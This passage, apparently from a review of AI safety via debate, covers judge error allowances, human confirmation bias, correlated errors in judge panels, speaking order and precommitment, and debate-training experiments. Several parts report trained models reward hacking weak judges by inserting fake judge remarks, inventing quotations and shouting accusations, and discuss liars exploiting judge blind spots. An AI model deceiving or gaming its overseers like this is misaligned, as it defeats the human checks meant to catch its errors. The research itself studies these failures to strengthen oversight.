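When Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can use his allowance to correct the judge. If the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can correct every mistake, leaving Alice none to exploit. When her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use his allowance to add errors to those the judge already makes. Up to a fraction 2ε of the answers may then be wrong, so Alice is certain to win if her argument tolerates that many errors.

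This protection puts honest Alice at a disadvantage whenever the truth has only fragile arguments. She may lose such a debate even if the judge would have answered every question in it correctly, because Bob can overwrite correct answers.

### Storing Bob's choices in a copy of him

Bob can't write R down, because it has to cover every question the judge might receive. Irving gets around this by borrowing a device from cross-examination: after the debaters see the question, the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Asking Cliff whether he would reject a particular answer shows whether R marks that question. Cliff returns to his saved state after each query, so he can't adjust his choices to suit the debate.

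Before the debate starts, the protocol draws questions at random and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many. This needs no human effort, since only Cliff responds. If he may reject 1 per cent, he should reject about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions, give or take ten or so, so a rate of 1.5 per cent would be easy to detect. Alice and Bob then debate as usual, except that Bob may overwrite any answer Cliff rejects. Both debaters can take Cliff's choices into account.

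The difficulty is that Cliff must settle his whole policy before he knows which way the argument will go. Building him gradually during the debate might help, but Irving doesn't know how to do it. Different branches of an argument can put the same question to the judge, so one can't just divide the allowance among the branches.

The result about robust arguments also assumes unlimited debaters. A debater of limited size can use only sets of questions that a small program can describe. Some of the judge's real errors may have no such description, so Bob couldn't mark them. Irving's intuition is that "something meaningful can still be said, but not with confidence". In the prover-estimator protocol, published a month later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the debaters' computing power but assume the judge's answer in the last round is correct.

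### Questions people meet and questions debate produces

A claim that people are wrong about 1 per cent of questions means little unless it specifies which questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally get from those that reach the judge at the end of debates between well-trained debaters, and the two sets may have almost nothing in common.

Suppose people are wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, and trained debaters end half their debates on those questions. The judge is then wrong at the end of half the debates, even though the error rate on normal questions is still 1 per cent.

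Developers can find out which questions their debaters produce by running the debaters, but they may not know the natural distribution. Measuring errors on the debaters' own questions avoids the problem in the example, but further training can change what the debaters ask, so an error rate measured halfway through training may not hold at the end. Irving stresses that the limit of ε is still an assumption about people, whichever distribution is used.

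### Objections to the allowance

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. Many of the most important questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving suggested two approaches. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can answer more accurately than a single judge, and comparing their answers with the judge's gives some information about the judge's error rate. Developers would also need to know the distribution of questions, which Irving concedes is hard. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

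Comparing judges with experts can reveal careless mistakes, but it misses any that the experts share. The second approach measures how large an allowance the system can tolerate, but the judge's real error rate may be higher. If developers set the allowance at 1 per cent and the judge is wrong about 3 per cent of questions, an honest Bob can correct at most a third of the mistakes, and Alice may base her case on the rest.

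In his other objection, Wei Dai imagined replacing the judge with a halting oracle, a hypothetical box that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and Bob's allowance lets him overwrite the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all possible programs. Only a tiny share of programs bears on the one in dispute, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his limit. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

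The same thing happens in the debate about 99 papers if the collection of questions grows from 1,000 to a million. One per cent is then 10,000 questions, so Bob can overwrite the answers about all 99 papers even if every paper supports Alice, and even though her argument is no weaker than before. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question. Bob does so in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

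Counting errors only among the questions that bear on the disputed claim would stop Bob from doing this. With an allowance of 1 per cent of 99 questions, he couldn't overwrite even one. But this would require a much stronger assumption about people, that they are right about 99 per cent of the questions on every topic, even those they understand least. The original version lets them be hopeless at a few topics if they do well elsewhere.

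Another commenter thought one number was too simple to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skill. Some of these mistakes are close to random, but manipulation tends to produce errors in a predictable direction.

### People who already expect an answer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a plausible source of systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it in people checking an AI system's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language.

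For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they had been told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

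GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75 per cent. Participants with the research questions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been at least as accurate, on average, as either group.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would also sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but their confidence should fall on average over wrong answers.

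The participants' explanations suggest that this happened partly because many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Their searches were also poorly aimed. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

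A debate would give such a judge an opposing debater whose task is to find the contrary evidence. The main experiment had no such opponent, but an earlier one by Recchia and colleagues came slightly closer. There, 192 people answered questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them also read a short AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who only talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time. People who also read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. One argument for each side is still far from a debate with replies, and Recchia and colleagues say their results show little about stronger methods.

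They also worry about judges who know, or think they know, what the AI system believes. A person asked whether a powerful system is trustworthy may already lean towards yes because it has been right about so much else. Hiding the system's answer wouldn't remove this bias if the judge could guess it.

### Debate before judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested full debates on people, about half of whom began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The researchers collected 507 judgements from the participants on ten scientific and technical topics.

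Among people who judged one debate alone and then answered its question, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, the change from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent was not significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges with either mainstream or sceptical views were 70.1 per cent accurate after debates about COVID-19.

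So debate can correct false beliefs, but it leaves many in place. More than two in five judges were still wrong after the debates on scientific topics. More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right, but in a larger sample that included judges who later discussed the debate in groups, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

The debaters in this experiment argued for statements the researchers had assigned, and they didn't know what the judges believed. A Bob who could choose his claims to suit a particular judge might do better, and the theory has to deal with that kind of opponent. Carro and colleagues accordingly say their results concern the average case, not the worst one.

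Some AI judges moved the other way. When instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debates to 8 per cent after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs in the same way, improved from under 4 per cent to 20 per cent. The models were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons, so part of the effect may come from how each model handled that conflict.

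### What more judges can add

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If seven independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 71 per cent of the time. But on a question where each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 29 per cent of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. People may do well on average and still be wrong more often than right on particular questions, and an informed opponent would look for those questions.

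Shared errors also limit what a panel can add. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, explains this with a standard formula. Let K be the number of judges, ε the chance that each one errs, and r the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the share of the panel that is wrong is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If r is 0, seven judges cut the variance to a seventh of one judge's. If r is one half, they cut it only to four sevenths, and no number of judges can bring it below one half. If r is 1, extra judges change nothing. In the study, the top models shared most of their mistakes, and the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge.

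Carro and colleagues found the same problem with copies of one model. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 where some copies had false beliefs, a majority vote after the debate was right 54 per cent of the time with three judges and 56 per cent with seven, not a significant difference. Groups of human judges did better, with the majority right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. That is encouraging for panels of people with varied views, but it doesn't show how they would do against debaters who had studied the views they share.

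### Guarantees with a fallible checker

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a person who makes mistakes, in a setting with one AI system instead of two debaters. The person checks details of the AI's claim one at a time. The claim fails at the first failed check and passes once enough checks have succeeded. Someone must supply limits in advance on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

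Suppose the AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, and the person uses a random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person overlooks one failed test in ten, a wrong product passes each test at most 55 per cent of the time, and eight tests bring the chance of accepting it below 1 per cent. But each extra test also makes the person more likely to reject a correct product. If they mistakenly reject one in one test out of 50, a correct product passes all eight only 85 per cent of the time.

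The theorem holds against an AI system of unlimited power that adapts to everything the person does, and it doesn't require the person's mistakes to be independent. But the two limits must hold after every possible exchange. If the AI can steer the person towards checks that they reliably get wrong, the limits fail and the guarantee no longer applies. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a second AI model played the checker and no people took part, so the results don't show how small the limits could be for a person.

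### Evidence that fails together

Judges can also go wrong when they combine answers that are each sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods lack a good way to handle correlated evidence. Irving, one of the paper's four authors, also helped propose debate.

Their concern is AI systems that do safety research. This research should produce an overall estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be covertly pursuing its own aims. The estimate would draw on many studies, whose uncertainties overlap because the studies share assumptions and methods. AI researchers built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, and the people who review their work share biases.

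Suppose ten studies all find that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rely on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and its being false would make every study misleading, the chance is one in five. The uncertainty stated in each study may be correct in both cases.

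This is a problem for a debate that splits the overall claim into one subclaim per study. Bob can dispute any of the studies and find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the rule for combining them. He could instead claim that the studies share an assumption. If the debate turned to that, the judge would have to decide how strongly the studies depend on one another, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect training on human approval to make this worse, because the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue from reasoning and examples, and did not test how debaters handle such evidence.

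### Measurements that would decide the matter

Researchers could test Irving's condition by comparing the judge's error rate on the questions that trained debaters produce with the share of wrong answers that arguments for true claims can survive. If judges were wrong about 1 per cent of these questions and most true claims had arguments that survived errors on 2 per cent, the honest side could usually win. If the arguments survived errors on only 0.1 per cent, Alice would lose many debates in which she was right. Researchers could estimate both figures on questions that experts can answer but the judge can't, like the physics puzzles in Barnes and Christiano's debates.

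Besides the judge's average error rate, researchers would need to measure how much more often the judge errs when an opponent has more false claims to choose from. They could let a skilled opponent choose one false claim from a set of 10, then from a set of 100, and record how often the judge accepts it. If the judge made independent mistakes on 1 per cent of claims, an opponent who knew all of those mistakes would succeed about 10 per cent of the time with the smaller set and 63 per cent with the larger one. Debate would look more promising if the success rate stopped rising as the set grew.

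It would also help to know whether honest replies to the same false claim tend to fail together. Suppose researchers took 1,000 false claims that judges at first found convincing, and tested ten honest replies to each. If each reply failed half the time, independently of the others, about one claim would survive all ten. If judges also had a blind spot for one claim in 100, meaning that every honest reply to it failed, about eleven would survive. Showing all ten replies to one judge would reveal that judge's blind spots, and showing each reply to a different judge would reveal blind spots that people share.

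All these tests need questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Developers would still have to assume that people's errors on those questions are no more common and no more closely linked than on the test questions. Wei Dai's objection about measurement applies to that assumption as much as to ε.

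## Who speaks first, who speaks last and who must commit

A debater who knows the judge's weak points still needs a turn at the right moment to use them. The order of speaking can help her in three ways. She may get to choose what the debate is about, she may speak last, or she may see what her opponent has committed to before she commits herself. She can have any one of these advantages without the other two.

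### Three advantages of position

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a drug is safe, and both must stick to the topic the first speaker raises. The judge finds that the clinical trials support Alice and the case reports support Bob, whatever else the two say.

| Topic of the debate | Winner |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Alice |
| Case reports | Bob |

Whoever opens wins by choosing the ground. The second speaker hears the opening and has the last word, but neither helps.

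The last word decides a debate in which every statement changes the judge's mind. The holiday debate could go like this:

| Last statement before the ruling | Winner |
|---|---|
| Bob: Bali is warmer than Alaska | Bob |
| Alice: the passport won't arrive in time | Alice |
| Bob: the expedited service takes two weeks | Bob |
| Alice: the expedited service is closed this month | Alice |

Both debaters could know this whole exchange in advance, so neither learns anything by going second. The winner depends only on where the debate stops. Irving and colleagues consider debate not to be working if new statements still change the judge's mind at the end, and they suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points.

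The third advantage appears in the earlier example where Alice hides one false step in a long argument and Bob has time to check half of it.

| | Bob checks the first half | Bob checks the second half |
|---|---|---|
| False step in the first half | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| False step in the second half | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Here the only thing that matters is who sees the other's choice before choosing.

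### When order cannot matter

Alice and Bob can protect themselves in this last game by tossing a coin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this kind of protection is always available in a finite zero-sum game for two players. Let x be the probabilities with which Alice chooses among her plans, y the probabilities with which Bob chooses among his, and V(x, y) her expected payoff. Then

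max over x of (min over y of V(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of V(x, y)).

The left side is what Alice can guarantee herself if she announces her probabilities first, and the right side is what she gets if Bob announces his first. In the example both are 0, because each player wins half the time.

Under the theorem, the opponent may see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In a turn-by-turn debate, Bob hears what Alice actually said, so swapping their speaking order creates a different game that may have a different value. The theorem shows only that, for a fixed speaking order, a debater loses nothing by announcing an optimal plan for the whole debate.

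It also requires that the players can choose among their plans at random, with any probabilities they like. If Alice and Bob can't randomise at all, whoever commits first in the example loses. Partial limits can matter too. Suppose the argument has three parts, Bob can check one, and his program can choose at random between at most two of them. If he commits first, Alice hides the false step in the part he never checks. If she commits first, her best plan is to pick one of the three parts at random, and he catches her one time in three.

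Proofs about limited debaters must therefore specify who commits first. In prover-estimator debate, Alice does, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues can construct the honest Bob only once her strategy is fixed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) studies a game in which the verifier commits first and judges solutions from a prover who may be helpful or deceptive. The paper proves that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

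A fixed number of turns can also make order matter. For example, Alice might claim that some group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, and Bob might deny it. If the debate has only one turn and Alice gets it, she can list the group, but if Bob gets it, he has no known short way to show that no such group exists. When more turns are available, the rules can require the judge to ignore the first one, and the debate then continues as if the other debater had opened.

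The order of speakers hardly affects how much a judge has to read. In their work on debate query complexity, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that changing who speaks first changes the number of bits the judge must read by at most one. Their count allows debates of any length and assumes all-powerful debaters, so an honest debater can find the winning reply whether it speaks first or second.

An honest debater with limited computing power may need to speak first to win. Let x again be the product of two large secret primes, with Alice claiming that x is prime and Bob that it isn't, and suppose the second speaker has to find a fault in the first speaker's argument. If Alice opens with her ten intervals, Bob loses because he can't find the one that contains a factor, though an unlimited Bob could. If Bob opens by writing out every step of a quick primality test, he wins because there is no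 wrong step for Alice to find.

### The 2018 image game

Irving and colleagues ran an experiment that varied both the order of play and the rules on commitment, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

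Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge had six, or four in another version. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. One player argued for the true digit and the other lied. A search program, not a trained model, chose each move for both players by trying out 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, so both could exploit the judge's mistakes.

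With precommitment, both players named a digit before the first pixel, and the judge ruled for whichever it scored higher. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Without precommitment, the liar named no digit and won if the judge scored any wrong digit highest of the ten. The table gives the percentage of images on which the honest player won.

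| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Average | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The experiment's best-known results are the averages with precommitment, a rise from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. About half of the first rise and more than two thirds of the second disappear without precommitment. When the honest player moved first with four pixels and no precommitment, it did barely better than random pixels.

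Precommitment helps the honest player because she knows which lie to refute. In an example game from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, and the honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. Many 9s do have ink there, so this reply would work less well against a liar who could still switch to 9. Without precommitment, she has to choose pixels that count against all nine wrong digits.

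Precommitment also removed most of the advantage of moving second. Without it, the honest player won more often when the liar moved first, by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. With precommitment, the difference was about 3 points in both versions.

Moving second can't hurt a player much in this game. Suppose the honest player can force a win by moving first. If she has to move second, she can ignore the liar's first pixel and play her planned opening, then answer each of his pixels one turn late. The judge ends up with the same pixels as if she had moved first, provided the liar hasn't already revealed a pixel she needs. The liar can use the same strategy. It works because the judge sees only which pixels the players revealed, whereas in a spoken debate a late reply may be less effective. Part of the measured gap may also come from the search program, which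 has fewer moves to look ahead when it plays last.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. Players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show a black spot where an 8 would have ink, which would have easily disproved an 8.

They expected any advantage from order in real debates to be measurable, and proposed three remedies:

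- The debaters could make their statements simultaneously at each step. This treats them equally but may make the game noisier or harder to learn.
- The judge could see two debates on the same question with the seats swapped, a control that experiments with language models also use. This doubles the judge's reading.
- The judge could give one side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5. This requires a judge who can give scores instead of just naming a winner.

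### Committing to the same answer

In the 2018 game, the liar had to name a wrong digit, but in the debate that Irving and colleagues propose for training, both debaters may give the same answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version of the game that allows this, which changes the effect of when Bob commits. The judge sees 4 of each image's 36 squares. Alice names a digit first, and then she and Bob choose the squares.

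In one set of tests, the judge trained on debates under each rule and saw the squares but not the digits the debaters had named. With two squares from Alice followed by two from Bob, its accuracy on MNIST was as follows:

| When Bob names a digit | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right after Alice, before any squares | 58.4% |
| After all the squares | 87.8% |
| Never (he only attacks Alice's digit) | 92.3% |

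The first figure is slightly below the 60.6 per cent that a judge achieved with random squares. When Alice names a digit that Bob can't beat, he does best to name the same one. Their payoffs are then equal whatever the judge sees, so neither has a reason to reveal anything useful. Alice's digit was still right 93.8 per cent of the time, so the evidence got worse rather than the answer. If Bob names his digit last, Alice must keep showing good evidence because he may still find a rival digit. When the judge could also see the digits the debaters named, its accuracy was between 93 and 94.1 per cent under all three rules.

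Unlike the 2018 experiment, this version also compared debate with a single adviser who chose all four squares and with the judge's average opinion over every possible set of four squares. With a judge trained only on random squares, Alice's answer at full strength was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the single adviser's, depending on the images. But when both debaters were equally strong, her answer was never more than 2.9 points better than the judge's average opinion. When the judge had trained on the protocol it was judging, debate did not do meaningfully better than the single adviser.

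Some of the rise in 2018 may therefore have come from an opponent who stopped the liar from picking a rare, misleading set of pixels. That is useful, but in theory debate can do more, by letting the judge learn something it couldn't have worked out from random evidence.

### Five facts and time for two

Order can also help the judge. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a question that depends on five facts. Each fact independently favours Alice or Bob with equal probability, so there are 32 equally likely cases. The side with at least three facts is right. The debaters know all five facts, but the judge knows none. A debater can prove a fact that favours their own side but can't fake one, and the judge has time to hear only two. The judge announces in advance which facts will win the debate. Each case where the wrong side wins counts as a mistake.

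| Procedure | Fewest possible mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| Alice shows two facts and Bob is silent | 4 |
| Each shows one fact at the same time | 5 |
| Alice shows one fact, then Bob shows one | 3 |

If Alice speaks alone and the judge accepts any two facts, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where she has exactly two. The judge does better by requiring either two of facts 1, 2 and 3 or both of facts 4 and 5. Anyone with three or more of the five facts has such a pair, so Alice still wins whenever she should. She wins wrongly in only four cases, where she has one of the accepted pairs and no other facts.

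With simultaneous arguments, one of the best rules places the facts in a circle and lets Bob win if his fact is next to Alice's. Suppose facts 1 and 2 favour Alice and the rest favour Bob. Bob needs fact 5 to beat fact 1 and fact 3 to beat fact 2, but he has to choose without knowing which fact Alice will show. Each side can therefore guarantee itself only an even chance of winning, as in the game of hiding a false step. Each of the ten cases like this counts as half a mistake.

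When Bob speaks second, this rule makes only three mistakes:

| Alice shows | Replies that beat it | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Fact 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Fact 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Fact 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Fact 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Alice wrongly wins if she has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4. She wrongly loses if she has exactly facts 1, 3 and 5, because Bob can answer anything she shows.

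No rule of this kind does better. Each of Alice's five openings wins if she also holds all the facts that would have beaten it, so a rule has at most five winning sets of facts. A winning set of one fact causes at least five mistakes, and each set of two causes one, so three or more sets of two cause at least three. If no set has fewer than three facts, the rule covers at most five of the ten cases in which Alice has exactly three, so it makes at least five mistakes. With one set of two, it covers at most seven of those cases and makes at least four mistakes in all. With two sets of two, it covers at most nine and makes at least three mistakes in all.

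Oddly, under this rule neither fact 1 nor fact 3 beats the other. All five facts carry equal weight, so the strength of a reply must depend on which fact it answers. If Alice shows fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3, he has passed over the winning reply, fact 2, and the judge can infer that fact 2 favours Alice. Two facts then favour her and one favours Bob, so she needs only one of the remaining two and is right with probability 3/4. The judge couldn't have drawn this inference if Bob had shown his fact without knowing hers.

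A judge who announces a rule might later want to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* (2001) shows that their rule avoids this problem in one equilibrium, where both debaters play well and the verdict the rule requires is also the judge's best guess after hearing them. But the paper also describes an equilibrium that seems more natural, in which each debater goes through the facts in order and the judge makes seven mistakes.

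People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute about which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The student had time to cite only one of two equally good reports supporting their own side, one on Wednesday's programmes and the other on Thursday's. About 69 per cent thought Wednesday was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein present this as support for an intuition, not as an established finding.

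The three mistakes also depend on the rule that debaters can only show facts. If Alice could instead claim three facts by number, and Bob won by proving that one of them favoured him, the judge would never make a mistake and would need to check only one fact. The debate about primes uses the same device, since Alice commits to a large claim and Bob picks the part to test.

### An even or odd number of debaters

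*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a debate with any number of debaters, who all know which of two answers is true. They state their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, they each present evidence for their own answer over many rounds, and the judge picks the answer with the higher score. One debater, chosen at random from those who gave the winning answer, receives a payoff of 1.

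The result depends on two small numbers, λ and ε. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of a true one, so the truth is slightly easier to support if λ is positive. Every debater also receives ε if the judge ends up with the truth, so they would all slightly prefer the judge to be wrong if ε is negative. With n debaters, λ must be smaller than 1/n in size and ε smaller than 1/n².

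Sornwanee proves that if λ is positive and ε is negative, all the debaters tell the truth when there is an even number of them and all lie when the number is odd. If λ is negative and ε is positive, the outcomes are reversed.

With two debaters and a positive λ, backward induction shows that both tell the truth. They may both want the judge to be wrong, but they care more about winning. If they disagree, the true answer wins, so the second debater does best to tell the truth whatever the first has said. The first foresees this and tells the truth too.

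With three debaters, two always outweigh one, so λ no longer matters. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and has an even chance of the payoff on either side. A slight preference for the judge to be wrong is then enough to make the third debater choose the false answer. The second debater foresees this and lies if the first tells the truth, because lying gives a half share of the win and agreeing gives only a one-third share. The first debater would therefore be outweighed if it told the truth, so it lies too.

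The same reasoning covers the cases where λ and ε have the same sign:

| | Debaters prefer the judge to be right (ε > 0) | Debaters prefer the judge to be wrong (ε < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is easier to support (λ > 0) | All tell the truth | Truth if even, lies if odd |
| Truth is harder to support (λ < 0) | Lies if even, truth if odd | All lie |

With an even number of debaters, only λ matters, and with an odd number, only ε does. So whether the number is even or odd matters only when λ and ε lead to opposite outcomes. A designer who knew that truth was easier to support could use two debaters and ignore their slight preferences.

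The limits on size are essential. Suppose three debaters want the judge to be wrong, but λ is greater than 1, so one piece of true evidence outweighs two pieces of false evidence. A single truthful debater then beats two liars, and all three tell the truth. With two debaters, a stronger preference can reverse the result. If λ is positive but ε is below −1/2, the second debater would rather share a win for the false answer than win alone with the true one, and both lie.

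Speaking in turn is also essential when there are three debaters. If they answered simultaneously, everyone telling the truth and everyone lying would both be equilibria, since nobody gains by being the only one to disagree. With two debaters, a positive λ makes truth the dominant strategy in either order.

Unlike in zero-sum debate, ε gives all the debaters in this model a common interest in whether the judge is right. Debaters also cannot refute each other. They can only add evidence for their own answers, so two liars outweigh one truthful debater even if a single reply could have exposed them.

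## Whether real debates and training approach the equilibrium

An equilibrium describes debaters who already play well. Training has to produce such debaters from models that don't yet play well, using only a record of who won. It can fail even if honesty is the only equilibrium.

### How training can miss an equilibrium

In the earlier game, Alice hides one false step in either half of an argument and Bob has time to check one half. In equilibrium, both choose by coin toss. But if the loser of each debate switches to the choice that would have won, they fall into a cycle. Bob catches Alice in the first half, so she moves the false step to the second. He loses and starts checking the second half, so she moves back to the first. He then switches too, and after four debates they are back where they started. Each has used each half twice, so on average they have played the equilibrium. But an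 opponent who knew the pattern could have beaten either of them in any single debate. This matters for training because developers normally deploy the latest version of a model, not the average of all its versions.

Training can also stop too early because the remaining gain is too small to detect. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and five rounds, honesty guarantees Alice a payoff of only 1/4,096. If chance typically moves the payoff of a single debate by about 0.5, the random error in the average shrinks to 1/4,096 only after about four million debates.

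A debater also learns nothing about a move it never tries. Suppose Bob has a refutation that would always win but produces it only once in 100,000 attempts. After 50,000 debates, there is a 61 per cent chance that he has never used it. By then, both debaters' results may have levelled off even though Alice is still winning with a false claim.

### Training one model to play both sides

The best evidence that debate training can help comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single language model to play both Alice and Bob. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another AI model supplies the grades. Reward hacking means earning good grades by exploiting the grader's mistakes.)

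Alice writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge is a weaker model that doesn't change during training. It reads everything except the debaters' private reasoning, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

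| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, though it closes about 45 per cent of the gap to training on the correct answers. Bob made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without him, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten of her solutions included fake remarks from the judge or Bob. With Bob in the game, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is valuable on questions without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

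To see whether the debaters were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. At first, later versions did better against the same opponent. After about 40 per cent of the training run, neither side clearly improved, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. The versions they compared were 5 per cent of the run apart, so they could have missed a cycle shorter than that. All the versions also came from the same run, so the comparison couldn't reveal a tactic that neither debater had discovered.

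This stability depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, including many that Alice must have solved correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. If a long critique beats any solution before this judge, then writing one is Bob's equilibrium play, and training led him to it. The theorems exclude this case by assuming a judge who doesn't make such mistakes.

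A further test separated finding an error from convincing the judge of it. The researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to say whether her answer was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. An honest debater may therefore know that a claim is false and still lose. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

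Alice's answers could also improve while the arguments got worse. In one version, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capital letters. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level under the stronger judge, but her replies used the same kind of bluster. Trained debaters also exploited the judge in the mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, where the critic raised spurious objections.

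So debate training can reward correct answers without making honesty the best way to argue. This may be good enough for a deployed system that only states its answer, but it is a problem if people also rely on Bob's objections after training, as they do in doubly-efficient debate.

### Whether the opponent has to learn too

The original proposal relies on Bob improving along with Alice, so that he keeps finding the flaws in her latest arguments. Kenton and colleagues tried a fixed Bob in preliminary runs, and the results were no better than with no Bob at all. They concluded that training him is essential.

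In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result using a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker judge scored every combination. The group then calculated what would happen if each debater drew several options at random and used the one that scored best for its side. With ten draws from 50 solutions, a debater picks the highest-scoring solution 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five 65 per cent of the time.

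Without a critic, selecting Alice's solutions in this way made her more accurate on visual puzzles. On programming problems, it raised her win rate but lowered her accuracy, so it was favoring wrong solutions that the judge accepted as correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any of the three kinds of task, which suggests that Bob may not need to learn.

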